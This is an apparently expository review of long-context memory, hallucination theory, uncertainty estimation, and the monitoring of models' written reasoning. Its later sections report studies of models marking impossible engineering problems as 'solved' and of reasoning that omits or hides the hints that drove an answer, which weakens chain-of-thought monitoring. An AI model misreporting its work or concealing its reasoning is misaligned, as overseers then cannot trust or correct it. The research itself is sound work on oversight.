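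Retrieval needs little memory because only the best-matching passages enter the context window. Gollapudi and colleagues estimate that storing a collection as keys and values takes roughly a thousand times as much space as a search index does.

The main weakness of searching for passages is with questions that need several of them at once. Banerjee and colleagues searched 609 news articles for the answers to questions that each depended on two to four facts. The ten best passages contained at least one of the facts for 82 per cent of the questions, but all of them for only 19 per cent. GPT-5 answered 60 per cent of the questions correctly from these passages. When it received every article it needed, mixed with 20 others, it answered 86 per cent correctly. This shows that much of the error came from the search, but not that reading long texts is generally better than searching, because the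 researchers had guaranteed that the right articles were there.

Retrieval can also lose context, as critics say, because a passage cut out of a document no longer shows where it came from. Banerjee and colleagues tested this on a collection of research papers, with questions that identified a paper by an author's name or a few words of its title. The search found all the evidence for 43.5 per cent of the questions, and for 61.0 per cent after they added one line with the paper's title to every passage in the index. Answers also improved, but were still worse than when models read whole papers.

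On long tasks, much of what a model needs to remember is its own earlier work. Developers have the model summarise that work when its context window fills up, or let it save notes to files to open later. Anthropic tested such files with *Slay the Spire*, a card game in which a player builds a deck over many rounds. Access to the files improved Claude Fable 5's performance three times as much as Claude Opus 4.8's. Anthropic gives only the ratio, so the size of either improvement is unclear, but the result suggests that newer models are better at writing or using notes.

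Notes take up little storage, but the model has to select what to write before it is clear what the task will require. A note that reads "use the second fix" is useless to a model that no longer has the list of fixes, which is a small example of Denning's point that every context rests on an earlier one. This regress need not cause trouble if the software also keeps the full record, because the model can look up whatever the note leaves out. Disk storage can grow with the task, so the proof about fixed memories does not apply to the system as a whole. It remains uncertain whether the model will detect when it needs to consult the record.

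### Learning while in use

Another approach is to let part of the network learn while it reads. In *Titans* (2025), Ali Behrouz, Peilin Zhong and Vahab Mirrokni of Google use a small neural network as the memory. For each token, this network M learns to produce the token's value v when given its key k. Leaving out a term that carries over earlier changes, the update is

M_new = (1 − α) M − θ ∇‖M(k) − v‖².

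The last part adjusts the memory's weights to reduce its error, at a rate set by θ. A surprising token produces a large error, so the weights change more. The factor α makes old content fade, which frees capacity for new content. The researchers report that Titans handled texts of more than two million tokens and beat GPT-4 on a test that scatters facts through long documents. Their models had fewer than a billion weights, so the result may not carry over to larger models. The counting argument applies to this memory because its size is fixed.

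Test-time training goes further by updating some of the model's weights as it reads. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025), Tandon and colleagues had a model with 3 billion weights keep learning to predict the next token as it read. Its predictions improved with longer texts as much as those of an ordinary transformer, and at 128,000 tokens it ran 2.7 times as fast. But the transformer was far better at finding a single fact hidden in a long text. Compressing a text into weights seems to keep what helps predict the text in general but lose isolated details, such as where Yuki lives.

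*Nested Learning* (2025), by Behrouz and colleagues, proposes that different parts of a network should learn at different speeds, so that fast parts adapt to the current text while slow parts preserve what stays useful. A test model called Hope did somewhat better than transformers and Titans of similar size at predicting text and answering commonsense questions. These models were also small, with at most 1.3 billion weights.

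Lasting changes to a model's weights can also overwrite what it learned earlier. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Jessy Lin and colleagues, 2025), ordinary fine-tuning on new facts lowered a model's score on general-knowledge questions by 89 per cent. When the researchers instead gave the model a large set of memory slots and changed only those that the new facts used unusually heavily, the score fell by 11 per cent and the model learned the new facts equally well. Such severe forgetting is therefore a fault of the training method, though a network of fixed size cannot store an unlimited number of unrelated facts.

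*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld et al., 2026) uses a model's stronger reasoning in context to train its weights. One copy of the model acts as teacher, with a demonstration in its context window. Another copy attempts the task without the demonstration and learns to match the teacher's predictions. This taught new skills better than ordinary fine-tuning and caused less forgetting, and a single model could learn several skills in succession. The method needs more computation, however, and works only if the model can already learn the skill from a demonstration in its window.

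Developers have another reason for caution about changing the weights of a model in use. They test a model before release, and those tests apply to the weights it had at the time. A model that kept learning from its users could pick up bad habits, as models did when trained on examples of insecure code, so its developers would have to keep testing it. If it learned separately for each user, they would have to test a different set of weights for each one.

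## Tests that reward guessing: why models state falsehoods with confidence

Most tests that developers run on a model before release count its correct answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this scoring method helps explain why models confidently give false answers. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a strong open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, though his birthday is in autumn.

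They argue that training on text leaves a model with gaps that it fills with plausible guesses, and that later tests reward it for continuing to guess. The Nature version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), adds experiments with commercial models.

### Writing a true statement and recognising one

The theory starts by comparing writing statements with judging whether a statement is valid. Kalai and colleagues show that any language model can be used to judge validity, and that a model that makes many errors in judging must also make many in writing.

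Take a finite set of plausible texts and divide it into valid texts, V, and errors, E. Suppose that the training text contains no errors at all. The judge receives a mixture in which half the texts come from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random, and it has to tell them apart. A language model gives each text x a probability p̂(x), so it can judge by a simple rule, which is to accept x if p̂(x) is greater than 1/|E| and reject it otherwise. Here |E| is the number of errors in the set. Let err be the probability that the model produces an error when it writes, and let err_judge be the share of the mixture that it misjudges. Then

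err ≥ 2 × err_judge − |V| / |E| − δ.

The proof treats wrongly accepted errors and wrongly rejected valid texts separately:

1. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the mixture. The judge accepts it only if the model writes it with a probability above 1/|E|. Errors that the judge accepts therefore take up more than twice as much of the model's writing as of the judge's mixture.
2. The model writes each valid text that the judge rejects with a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they take up at most |V|/|E| of its writing. If rejected texts are more common than that in the training data, and the model writes rejected texts about as often as they occur there, the rest of what it writes in that group must be errors.

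The term δ measures how far the model departs from that match, as the difference between the share of the model's own writing that the judge accepts and the share of the training text that the judge accepts. Kalai and colleagues call a small δ a weak form of calibration and compare it to a weather forecaster whose average forecast matches how often it rains. Training by prediction pushes δ towards zero, because a model that gave the accepted texts too much or too little total probability could reduce its training error by rescaling its probabilities.

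The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. In the version of the theorem for questions, a question about a birthday has two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates, so the ratio is 2/364, or about 0.005.

That leaves the judge's error, which depends on the subject. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but birthdays don't, so the judge can do little better than guess at random on dates that never appeared in the training text. Its error is then close to a half, and the lower limit on err is close to 1.

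The proof covers any model that fits its probabilities to a body of text, whether or not it is a transformer or predicts one token at a time. But a model's design can add other errors. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The model receives the word as tokens such as "EEP" and "SEE" rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before answering, spelled the word out and counted one D.

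### Facts that appear only once

Einstein's birthday appears in the training text many times, while a less famous person's may appear once, in an obituary. Let sr be the number of questions whose answer appears exactly once, divided by the number N of training examples. For facts without any pattern, Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99 per cent,

err ≥ sr − 2 / |E| − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ,

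where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. Suppose that 20 per cent of the training examples are birthdays that appear once. With 100 million examples, the second term is about 0.005 and the third about 0.015, so a model with δ = 0 gets at least 18 per cent wrong. With only 10,000 examples, the third term is 0.90 and the theorem guarantees nothing. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated learner does about as well as this bound allows, so nobody can raise it much.

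Facts that appear only once in the training text matter because they indicate how many facts are missing, an idea that comes from Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher records 100 birds and 20 of them belong to species she has seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20 per cent. In the same way, the share of facts that appear once estimates how often a question will concern a fact that the training text left out. The model may remember an obituary it read once, but it guesses about people whose obituaries were not in the text.

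The result extends the bound that Kalai and Vempala proved in 2024. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the earlier work treats only what the source contains as fact, so a model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating whenever it wrote something absent from Wikipedia, even if it was true. The new version lets E be any set of errors, including plausible falsehoods. But the theorem about single appearances still assumes that each answer is random and independent of the others. This assumption suits birthdays better than most knowledge. For example, a model that has read once that a woman was born in Lyon can infer that she was born in France.

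The theorem also does not explain invented references. Real books and articles usually appear many times, in CVs and bibliographies, yet models have often cited ones that do not exist. Kalai and colleagues suspect that neural networks store titles less well than databases do. The invented court decisions in *Mata v. Avianca* may have had the same cause.

Adding "I don't know" to the training text does not remove the problem, because the theorem already covers training text that includes such answers. Someone who writes "I don't know Zdan's birthday" reports their own ignorance. A model that imitates such sentences learns how often people admit ignorance, but not which facts it lacks.

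A model can escape the bound by making δ large. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers using a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else, so it never states a falsehood. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no post-training. The system is badly calibrated in their sense, because "I don't know" appears far more often in its answers than in its training text, but it may be perfectly calibrated in the usual sense, which compares stated confidence with how often answers are right. The bound therefore describes a limit of present training, particularly the stage that copies the statistics of text.

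### Why guessing pays

Post-training could teach a model to abstain but often does not, which Kalai and colleagues blame on how tests are scored. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, an answer with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Guessing therefore raises the expected score, however small p is. A model that knows 60 answers out of 100 and has a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the others correctly scores 60 if it abstains on the rest, and 70 on average if it guesses.

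"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades replies to real users from 1 to 10. Its instructions assign a 3 or 4 to a reply that does not help the user and a 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as factual errors, so a hallucination may score higher than an honest refusal.

The effect shows in two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions:

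| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it gives more than three times as many wrong answers.

The same arithmetic applies to training by reward when a program marks each attempt right or wrong. It offers a simpler explanation of what Collins and Thorne call the response imperative than models' lack of a childhood, and developers can act on it. But the evidence that benchmarks cause hallucination is indirect. Kalai and colleagues plausibly argue that developers choose data, designs and algorithms with benchmark scores in mind, but they do not measure how many false answers result. GPT-5-mini also shows that a developer can train a model to abstain even though most leaderboards still penalise abstaining.

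### Charging for wrong answers

Their remedy is to give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for an error, where t is the confidence a model should have before it answers. An answer with probability p of being right then earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 an error costs 3 points. A model that is 80 per cent sure gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 70 per cent sure loses 0.2. At t = 0.5 an error costs 1 point, and at t = 0.9 it costs 9. (The 2025 preprint gives the penalty at 0.75 as 2, a misprint.)

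The American SAT once penalised wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose also stating the penalty in each question. Otherwise test designers have to decide for everyone how bad an error is, even though a wrong expansion of an acronym does less harm than a wrong weight limit for a lift. When the penalty is stated, the same model can do best at every threshold by guessing when there is no penalty and abstaining when the penalty is high. When told that errors carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini answered nearly every SimpleQA question and got 21.8 per cent right, slightly ahead of o4-mini's 20.2 per cent.

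Kalai and colleagues then tried a simple way to reduce errors on four larger models. Each model answered a question twice and judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the system gave the first answer, and if not, it replied "I don't know". The published scores imply these results when the question did not mention a penalty:

| Model | Right, without and with the check | Wrong, without and with the check |
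|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 61% | 28%, 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 42% | 44%, 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 36% | 47%, 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 34% | 30%, 20% |

The check cut GPT-5's wrong answers by about two thirds, but a leaderboard that reported only accuracy would have ranked every model lower for using it. When the questions stated how answers would be scored, the check improved every model's score at every penalty. When wrong answers carried no penalty, the model had no reason to abstain, so it picked the better of its two answers.

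In the experiment, all four models had negative scores without the check when the stated penalty was 3 or 9, so they would have done better by never answering. With one exception, they abstained more as the penalty rose, but they still overestimated their chances of being right. A stated penalty gives developers a reason to improve a model's judgement of what it knows, but does not itself improve that judgement. Kalai and colleagues concede that users seldom specify a threshold, and that their scheme does not account for hedged answers such as "I would guess".

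### The claim that hallucination is inevitable

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* accepts that accuracy will never reach 100 per cent, because some questions have no answer that anyone could find, but denies that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can abstain. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, defend the opposite view with a diagonal argument, a method that Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It runs as follows:

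1. List all the models as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, counting each stage of a model's training as a separate model. List all possible questions as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on.
2. Define the correct answer to s₀ as something other than what h₀ answers, the correct answer to s₁ as something other than what h₁ answers, and continue down the list.
3. Every model is now wrong about at least one question.
4. To get more errors, define the correct answer to each question sᵢ as something that differs from the answers of all the models from h₀ to hᵢ. Only finitely many models are involved, so there is always another answer left. Model hₖ is then wrong about sₖ and every question after it.

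A computer could work out these "correct" answers by running the models and choosing answers that differ from theirs, so the argument does not depend on uncomputable truths.

The result assumes that every question has exactly one correct answer, that the model always returns some output, and that the model learns about the truth only from examples of questions with their correct answers. A single mismatch with the truth counts as a hallucination. Most importantly, the truth may be any computable function, including one designed to contradict the models on the list. The proof in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* also relies on this last assumption.

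Xu and colleagues grant that a model that never answers never hallucinates, but maintain that a model that answers any question outside its training data will hallucinate "in some formal world". This does not imply that it will hallucinate in the actual world. A pocket calculator answers sums that nobody has given it before, and it would be wrong in a formal world where 3 + 8 is 12, but it is reliable because people use it in a world where 3 + 8 is 11. To show that language models must err in practice, the argument would have to start from the questions people ask and their true answers.

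The theorem is also narrower than the paper's title suggests. Xu and colleagues write that it does not apply to a model that uses a search engine, a calculator or a database, since such a model has another source of information about the truth. They also list tasks that are too long for any existing model, such as writing out every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet. For n = 100 there are more than 10³⁰ strings, which is too many for a model to write out, but the model can truthfully say that it cannot do the task.

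Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) reply in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* that errors on infinitely many questions may still be extremely rare. Suppose people ask s₀ half the time, s₁ a quarter of the time, s₂ an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that is wrong about s₂₀ and every later question makes infinitely many errors, but the chance that any given question is one of those is 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million. Suzuki and colleagues prove that, with enough good data and knowledge of how long the inputs tend to be, a suitable learner can bring the probability of error as close to zero as anyone wants. The data required may be far more than anyone could collect, because the proof assumes nothing about language or truth that would let a learner infer one answer from another. Actual training data also contain many facts only once, and for those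 facts the bound of Kalai and colleagues applies to any model that copies the statistics of its text.

The limit in the diagonal argument applies to any computer, but, as with Imamura's theorem, a system can avoid the errors by leaving some questions unanswered.

### How often leading models guess

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models answer when they should have abstained. Its test, AA-Omniscience, asks factual questions, and what the firm calls the hallucination rate is

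wrong answers / (wrong answers + abstentions).

In other words, the rate measures how often a model guessed instead of declining when it did not answer correctly. Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026). *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, which it published in late October, reported 50 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon. By the same formula, the SimpleQA results above give 97 per cent for o4-mini and 25 per cent for GPT-5-mini.

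A low rate does not mean that a model knows much, since a model that declined every question would score zero. Nor does it mean that few of its answers are false. The share of all questions that a model gets wrong is

rate × (1 − accuracy).

The rate is the share of questions not answered correctly that the model got wrong instead of declining, so a model with a lower rate can still give more wrong answers. A model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly at the other 10 has a rate of 100 per cent. If another model answers 20 correctly, guesses wrongly at 20 and declines 60, its rate is only 25 per cent, although it gives twice as many wrong answers. The rate also ignores how sure the model claimed to be and whether it would have been right about some of the questions it declined. A test of isolated facts cannot show how often a model makes things up during a long task.

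Even so, leading models tested within a few weeks of each other ranged from 4 to 59 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that guessing is unavoidable for language models. The differences probably come from how developers train their models to handle uncertainty.

### Ways to report uncertainty

Abstention is a blunt instrument, because someone who has to act may prefer an answer with a 60 per cent chance of being right to no answer at all. Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train models to state such a figure. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and its reward is

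c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has probability p of being right, the average reward works out at

p² − (q − p)².

The model does best by stating its true chance of being right, q = p. Its expected reward is then p², which grows with p, so it also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. Without the first c in the reward, a model could get full marks by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating zero confidence. Kalai and colleagues note the same loophole in tests that measure only calibration. Damani and colleagues found that their reward improved calibration without reducing accuracy, even on kinds of task the model was not trained on, while ordinary right-or-wrong rewards made calibration worse. The reward therefore causes at least part of this kind of overconfidence.

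Comparing several answers to the same question can reveal that a model is guessing, and it requires no new training. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai, a clear sign that it had none stored. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* uses the word "confabulation" for answers that a model produces without enough knowledge and that change from one attempt to the next. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because a model can make the same mistake every time. GPT-4o, for example, would probably repeat its mistake on the familiar puzzle about Schrödinger's dead cat.

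Conformal prediction offers a guarantee. *Uncertainty Quantification Is Indispensable for Reliable Connectome-Based Graph Learning* (2026) describes it as a way to produce sets of predictions with rigorous guarantees of coverage and no assumption about how the data are distributed. In its basic form it works like this:

1. Set aside n questions with known answers that the model did not train on.
2. For each one, compute a score for how badly the correct answer fits the model's prediction, such as one minus the probability the model gave it.
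3. To be right 90 per cent of the time, sort the scores and take the one at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. With 999 questions, that is the 900th smallest.
4. For a new question, report every candidate answer whose score is no higher than that.

The reported set contains the correct answer at least 90 per cent of the time, even for a poor model, which produces larger sets. The guarantee requires new questions to be of the same kind as those set aside. It also holds only on average, so the sets can include the correct answer for nearly all easy questions and miss it for most hard ones. Open-ended text presents a further problem because it has no short list of candidate answers. Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM hallucinations via conformal abstention*, address this by using agreement between sampled answers as the score and the conformal step to determine how much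 agreement the model needs before it answers.

Scientists usually want an error bar. In *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces*, Edeling and Coveney (2026) compute one from uncertainty in a network's weights. Many slightly different sets of weights would fit the training data about equally well, and if their predictions for a new case differ, the prediction is uncertain. Exploring every combination of a million weights is impossible. Coveney had met a smaller version of this problem in CovidSim, a simulation of the COVID-19 pandemic with 940 inputs. Highfield (2026) recounts in *How Science Works* that Coveney's team picked out 60 inputs that looked interesting and found that 19 of them dominated the predictions.

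A single weight in a neural network has no such meaning, so Edeling and Coveney look for directions, which are combinations of weights that change together. They find the few directions in which a change affects the training error most sharply. Along direction j, they let the weights vary around their trained values with variance

σⱼ² = 1 / (βλⱼ + 1/σ₀²),

where λⱼ is how sharply the error curves in that direction, σ₀² is the variance they assume before seeing any data, and β sets how much the data count. They draw many sets of weights from this distribution, run the network with each, and use the spread of the outputs as the error bar. They add directions until intervals meant to contain 90 per cent of the results do so on data held back from training.

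The results depended heavily on the choice of β. In standard Bayesian statistics, β grows with the number of training examples, so the variance shrinks and the error bars become too narrow unless the method adds many more directions. Edeling and Coveney keep β independent of the number of examples. On a simple curve with added noise, their version needed 2 directions and the standard one needed 31. On data about the strength of concrete, with a network of about a million weights, their version needed 3, while the standard one still covered only about 60 per cent of the held-out results with 50. They chose the number of directions to reach the target coverage on those same held-out results, so the coverage partly reflects that choice.

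Edeling and Coveney also applied the method to a language model for molecules. But Highfield, who has written with Coveney, says that nobody has yet shown that the method can detect hallucinations in a chatbot. An error bar makes sense for the strength of concrete, which is a number that can be off by a little. It is less clear what an error bar on a paragraph would mean, or whether small changes to the weights would change a model's answer when it is asked for a birthday it has not learned.

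### Noticing a flaw and reporting success

These methods all address uncertainty about an answer. A model may also find that a question has no answer, but fail to report this where people will look. In *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem Yet Still Report It*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave 14 models 30 pairs of mechanics problems. One problem in each pair was sound, and the other had a single change that made it physically impossible. Every reply had to end with a status, "solved" or "cannot solve". The prompts did not warn that a problem might be flawed.

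One pair concerned a loaded beam on a bed that can push it up but cannot hold it down. By calculation, the left end lifts by 3.49 millimetres. In the flawed version, a gauge shows this end moving down by 2.84 millimetres, which is impossible. GPT-6 Astra replied that the problem could not be solved. Claude Fable 5.1 noted that the gauge reading contradicted the rest of the problem, but ignored it, solved for a beam that lifts and reported "solved". Claude Sonnet 5 took the reading as proof that the end had stayed down.

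GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each rejected all 30 flawed problems. Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 together failed to reject 12 of 90. All 12 replies mentioned the flaw, but in 11 the model answered a corrected problem and reported the original as solved. The model disclosed the correction in a field for reasons in six of those replies, and only in the surrounding text in the other five. A program that read only the status would have passed all 11 to an engineer as solved.

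Models that solved more sound problems were not always better at rejecting flawed ones. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 19 of 25 separate sound problems but rejected only 7 of the 30 flawed ones, while GPT-5.5 solved 16 and rejected 28. A rejection also did not always mean that the model had noticed a flaw: the open model gpt-oss-120b rejected 10 flawed problems and 14 sound ones, each time because the calculation was too hard to do by hand.

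Fable 5.1's reply about the beam is not obviously bad engineering, since a sensible engineer might also set aside a faulty reading and say so. The prompt offered no label for "solved after a correction". Yang and Wang later retested four models from one company, replacing the label "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asking the models to name and explain the defect. Three of the four rejected significantly more flawed problems, though three also solved fewer of the sound ones. The available labels therefore affected what the models reported. Other AI models, not people, judged which replies had stated a flaw, and Yang and Wang call that part of the study exploratory. However, separate numerical checks confirmed that the 11 answers fitted a corrected problem.

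In these cases, an auditor who read the whole reply would have found the flaw. This check works only as long as the reply accurately describes what the model did.

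## Checking the reasoning a model writes down and the activity inside it

Many models reason in writing before they answer, so an auditor who wants to know how a model reached an answer can start with that text. To find out whether it reports what influenced the answer, researchers plant an influence and see whether the text mentions it. Chen and colleagues published the best-known experiment of this kind in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave two models multiple-choice questions and added hints that pointed to one of the options. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, later ran the same six kinds of hint on other models:

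- an opinion about the answer, such as the user's own
- an answer that the model itself had supposedly given earlier
- a visual mark on one option
- an answer in the data attached to the question
- an answer in the code that would grade the reply
- an answer that someone had supposedly obtained improperly

The model answers each question with and without the hint. If it picks B without the hint and C when the hint points to C, the hint probably made the difference. The score is then

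faithfulness = (switches where the reasoning mentions the hint) / (all switches to the hinted option).

Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so lack of space does not explain the omissions. Further training that rewarded right answers raised these rates modestly and then stopped helping. A model that learned in training to exploit hints for reward mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time.

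These figures cover only cases where a planted hint changed the answer, so they do not mean that three quarters of what Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote was false. The text may have been accurate apart from leaving out the hint, but an auditor who read it would not have learned why the model chose C.

Young tested 12 models with openly available weights on 498 questions. Their scores for mentioning hints in their written reasoning ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Across all the models, the reasoning mentioned a supposed earlier answer only 35.5 per cent of the time and somebody's opinion 53.9 per cent of the time. A model's family and training method predicted its score better than its size did, which suggests that these omissions come from present training. The exact scores are uncertain because three ways of judging the same 10,276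 cases gave results up to 12.9 points apart, though this is much less than the 50-point gap between the best and worst models.

A simple keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. Young takes this as a sign that models systematically suppress what they have recognised. A simpler explanation is that a final answer is a summary, so it leaves most things out. Either way, someone who sees only the final answer learns much less about what influenced it.

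Models can also give misleading reasons when nobody has planted a hint. Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for contradictions in answers to ordinary questions. For example, a model might answer yes both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked whether it is shorter, giving a different argument each time. At least one of those arguments cannot have determined the model's answer. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but not entirely.

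An auditor also can't assume that a model that is usually right reports its reasoning faithfully. *RFEval* (2026) inserted a wrong line of reasoning and checked whether the model's answer followed from it. A model that keeps to the inserted reasoning is faithful but wrong. After adjusting for differences between models and tasks, *RFEval* found a correlation of 0.09 between accuracy and faithfulness, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

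### Using an explanation to predict behaviour

A hint is only one influence among many, and a good explanation should tell a reader more than whether a hint played a part. Mayne and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore test whether a model's explanation helps someone predict its other answers. A second model sees a question, the first model's answer and a similar question, and predicts the first model's answer to the similar one. It does this with and without the explanation, and the measure is

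gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it.

For example, a model might be asked whether a patient has diabetes, and the similar question might describe a patient who differs only in having a higher genetic risk. If the model's explanation gives blood sugar as the deciding factor, the predictor can expect the same answer for both patients.

Mayne and colleagues found that explanations help predict how models behave, so they contain information about that behavior. But the size of the gain also depends on the predictor. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) avoids using the strongest models as predictors because they guess so well without the explanation that seeing it improves their guesses less.

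Developers can train for this kind of usefulness. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) describes a model that did not disclose its deference to the user before training. After training, it reasoned its way to "yes", wrote that it was deferring to the user's opinion and answered "no". But the improvement generalized poorly. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the method gained 35 percentage points on planted hints but only 2 on more general questions.

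Karvonen and colleagues collected more varied training material by looking for odd behaviour in responses to real users' prompts. One user asked Google's Gemma 3 to explain a program with a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by max, rounds down and adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 attempts because of the inputs' names. When the researchers renamed them a and b, it made the mistake once in 30 attempts.

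They ran thousands of such experiments and trained models to predict whether a given change to a prompt would change their own behaviour. The models' predictions also improved on the hint test and on prompts from a new source, neither of which was included in training. Training them to explain their behaviour in free text gave mixed results. An auditor who can run the model doesn't need its prediction, because testing the change directly is more reliable. But the experiment shows that models can learn to report some of the causes of their behaviour, so their present failures to do so are at least partly due to how they are trained.

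### When a calculation has to pass through the text

A model can easily leave out a hint because using one takes very little computation. A long calculation is different. A transformer processes each token through a fixed number of layers, L. If each layer counts as one step, the model can carry out L steps one after another before it has to output something. Each token it writes then goes back in at the bottom layer, so after writing n tokens it can have carried out

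L × (n + 1)

successive steps. Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers, so it can do 80 successive steps without writing anything and about 80,000 if it first writes 1,000 tokens. Only the choice of token passes from the top layer back to the bottom. If a problem takes more than 80 successive steps, some intermediate results therefore have to pass through the text. Written reasoning can thus be informative about hard problems even if the same model leaves out hints.

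But the argument guarantees only that the text carries information, not that a reader can understand it. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, distinguish three ways in which written reasoning can be unfaithful, each with its own test:

- The model has already settled on the answer and the text justifies it afterwards. Planted hints can reveal this.
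- The model needs to write something in order to compute, but the words do not describe the computation. Researchers can change the text and see whether the answer changes as it should.
- The information lies in the choice or order of words instead of their meaning. If rewording the text makes the model do worse, the exact wording mattered.

The written reasoning may also be hard to read. When OpenAI published some of its agents' reasoning in an incident report, it added "plain-language interpretations" beside the original.

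The argument also does not apply to simple reasons behind complicated work. A model may need pages of text to write a program but only one step to favour the design that the user seems to like. The pages can then record the programming accurately but omit the reason for the design.

Models can also now do more without writing out their reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is substantially less useful for monitoring than that of its previous models, and that the model can complete a "greatly expanded" range of tasks without any written reasoning. Google DeepMind calls monitoring Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging compared to past models", though it still finds the model's reasoning legible and informative. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without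 writing out its reasoning.

Some of this may come from changes in design. Davies and Bearman mention press reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which OpenAI has not categorically confirmed. A network that runs its L layers k times for each token can do kL successive steps before it writes that token. Some research models keep their reasoning entirely in internal numbers. The need to write reasoning down is therefore a limit of one architecture, and auditors have benefited from it. Engineers have commercial reasons to remove this limit, since reasoning without text can be faster and cheaper.

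Outsiders cannot easily follow this trend. Davies and Bearman examined what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish and found that none reports a full set of tests for the three kinds of unfaithfulness. Each company mostly tests its own models in its own way, so the results are hard to compare. Davies and Bearman want developers to show qualified outsiders the original reasoning and relevant details of the architecture.

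### Translating activity into words

As models write less of their reasoning down, auditors have more need to look inside them. Tracing a calculation feature by feature, as researchers did for the sum 36 + 59, takes a lot of work for each prompt. A newer method asks a language model to describe another model's internal activity in ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built such a translator from two copies of the model they wanted to study:

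1. They record the activity at one token in one layer, which is a long list of numbers, h.
2. The first copy receives h and writes a description of it.
3. The second copy reads only the description and tries to reconstruct the numbers. Its attempt is ĥ.
4. Training rewards the first copy for descriptions that make the error ‖h − ĥ‖² small, and adjusts the second copy to reconstruct better.

Nobody needs to know in advance what the activity means, because the original numbers provide the test. The researchers measure success by

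1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activity. A reconstruction that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Their translators reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

This reward doesn't require a description to be true or even readable. In early runs, some translators improved their reconstructions while their text became garbled. The researchers therefore asked Claude Opus 4.5 to imagine what a model would be "thinking about" at a given point in a text, and first trained both copies on its summaries. This kept the descriptions readable but may have introduced Claude's assumptions about how models think.

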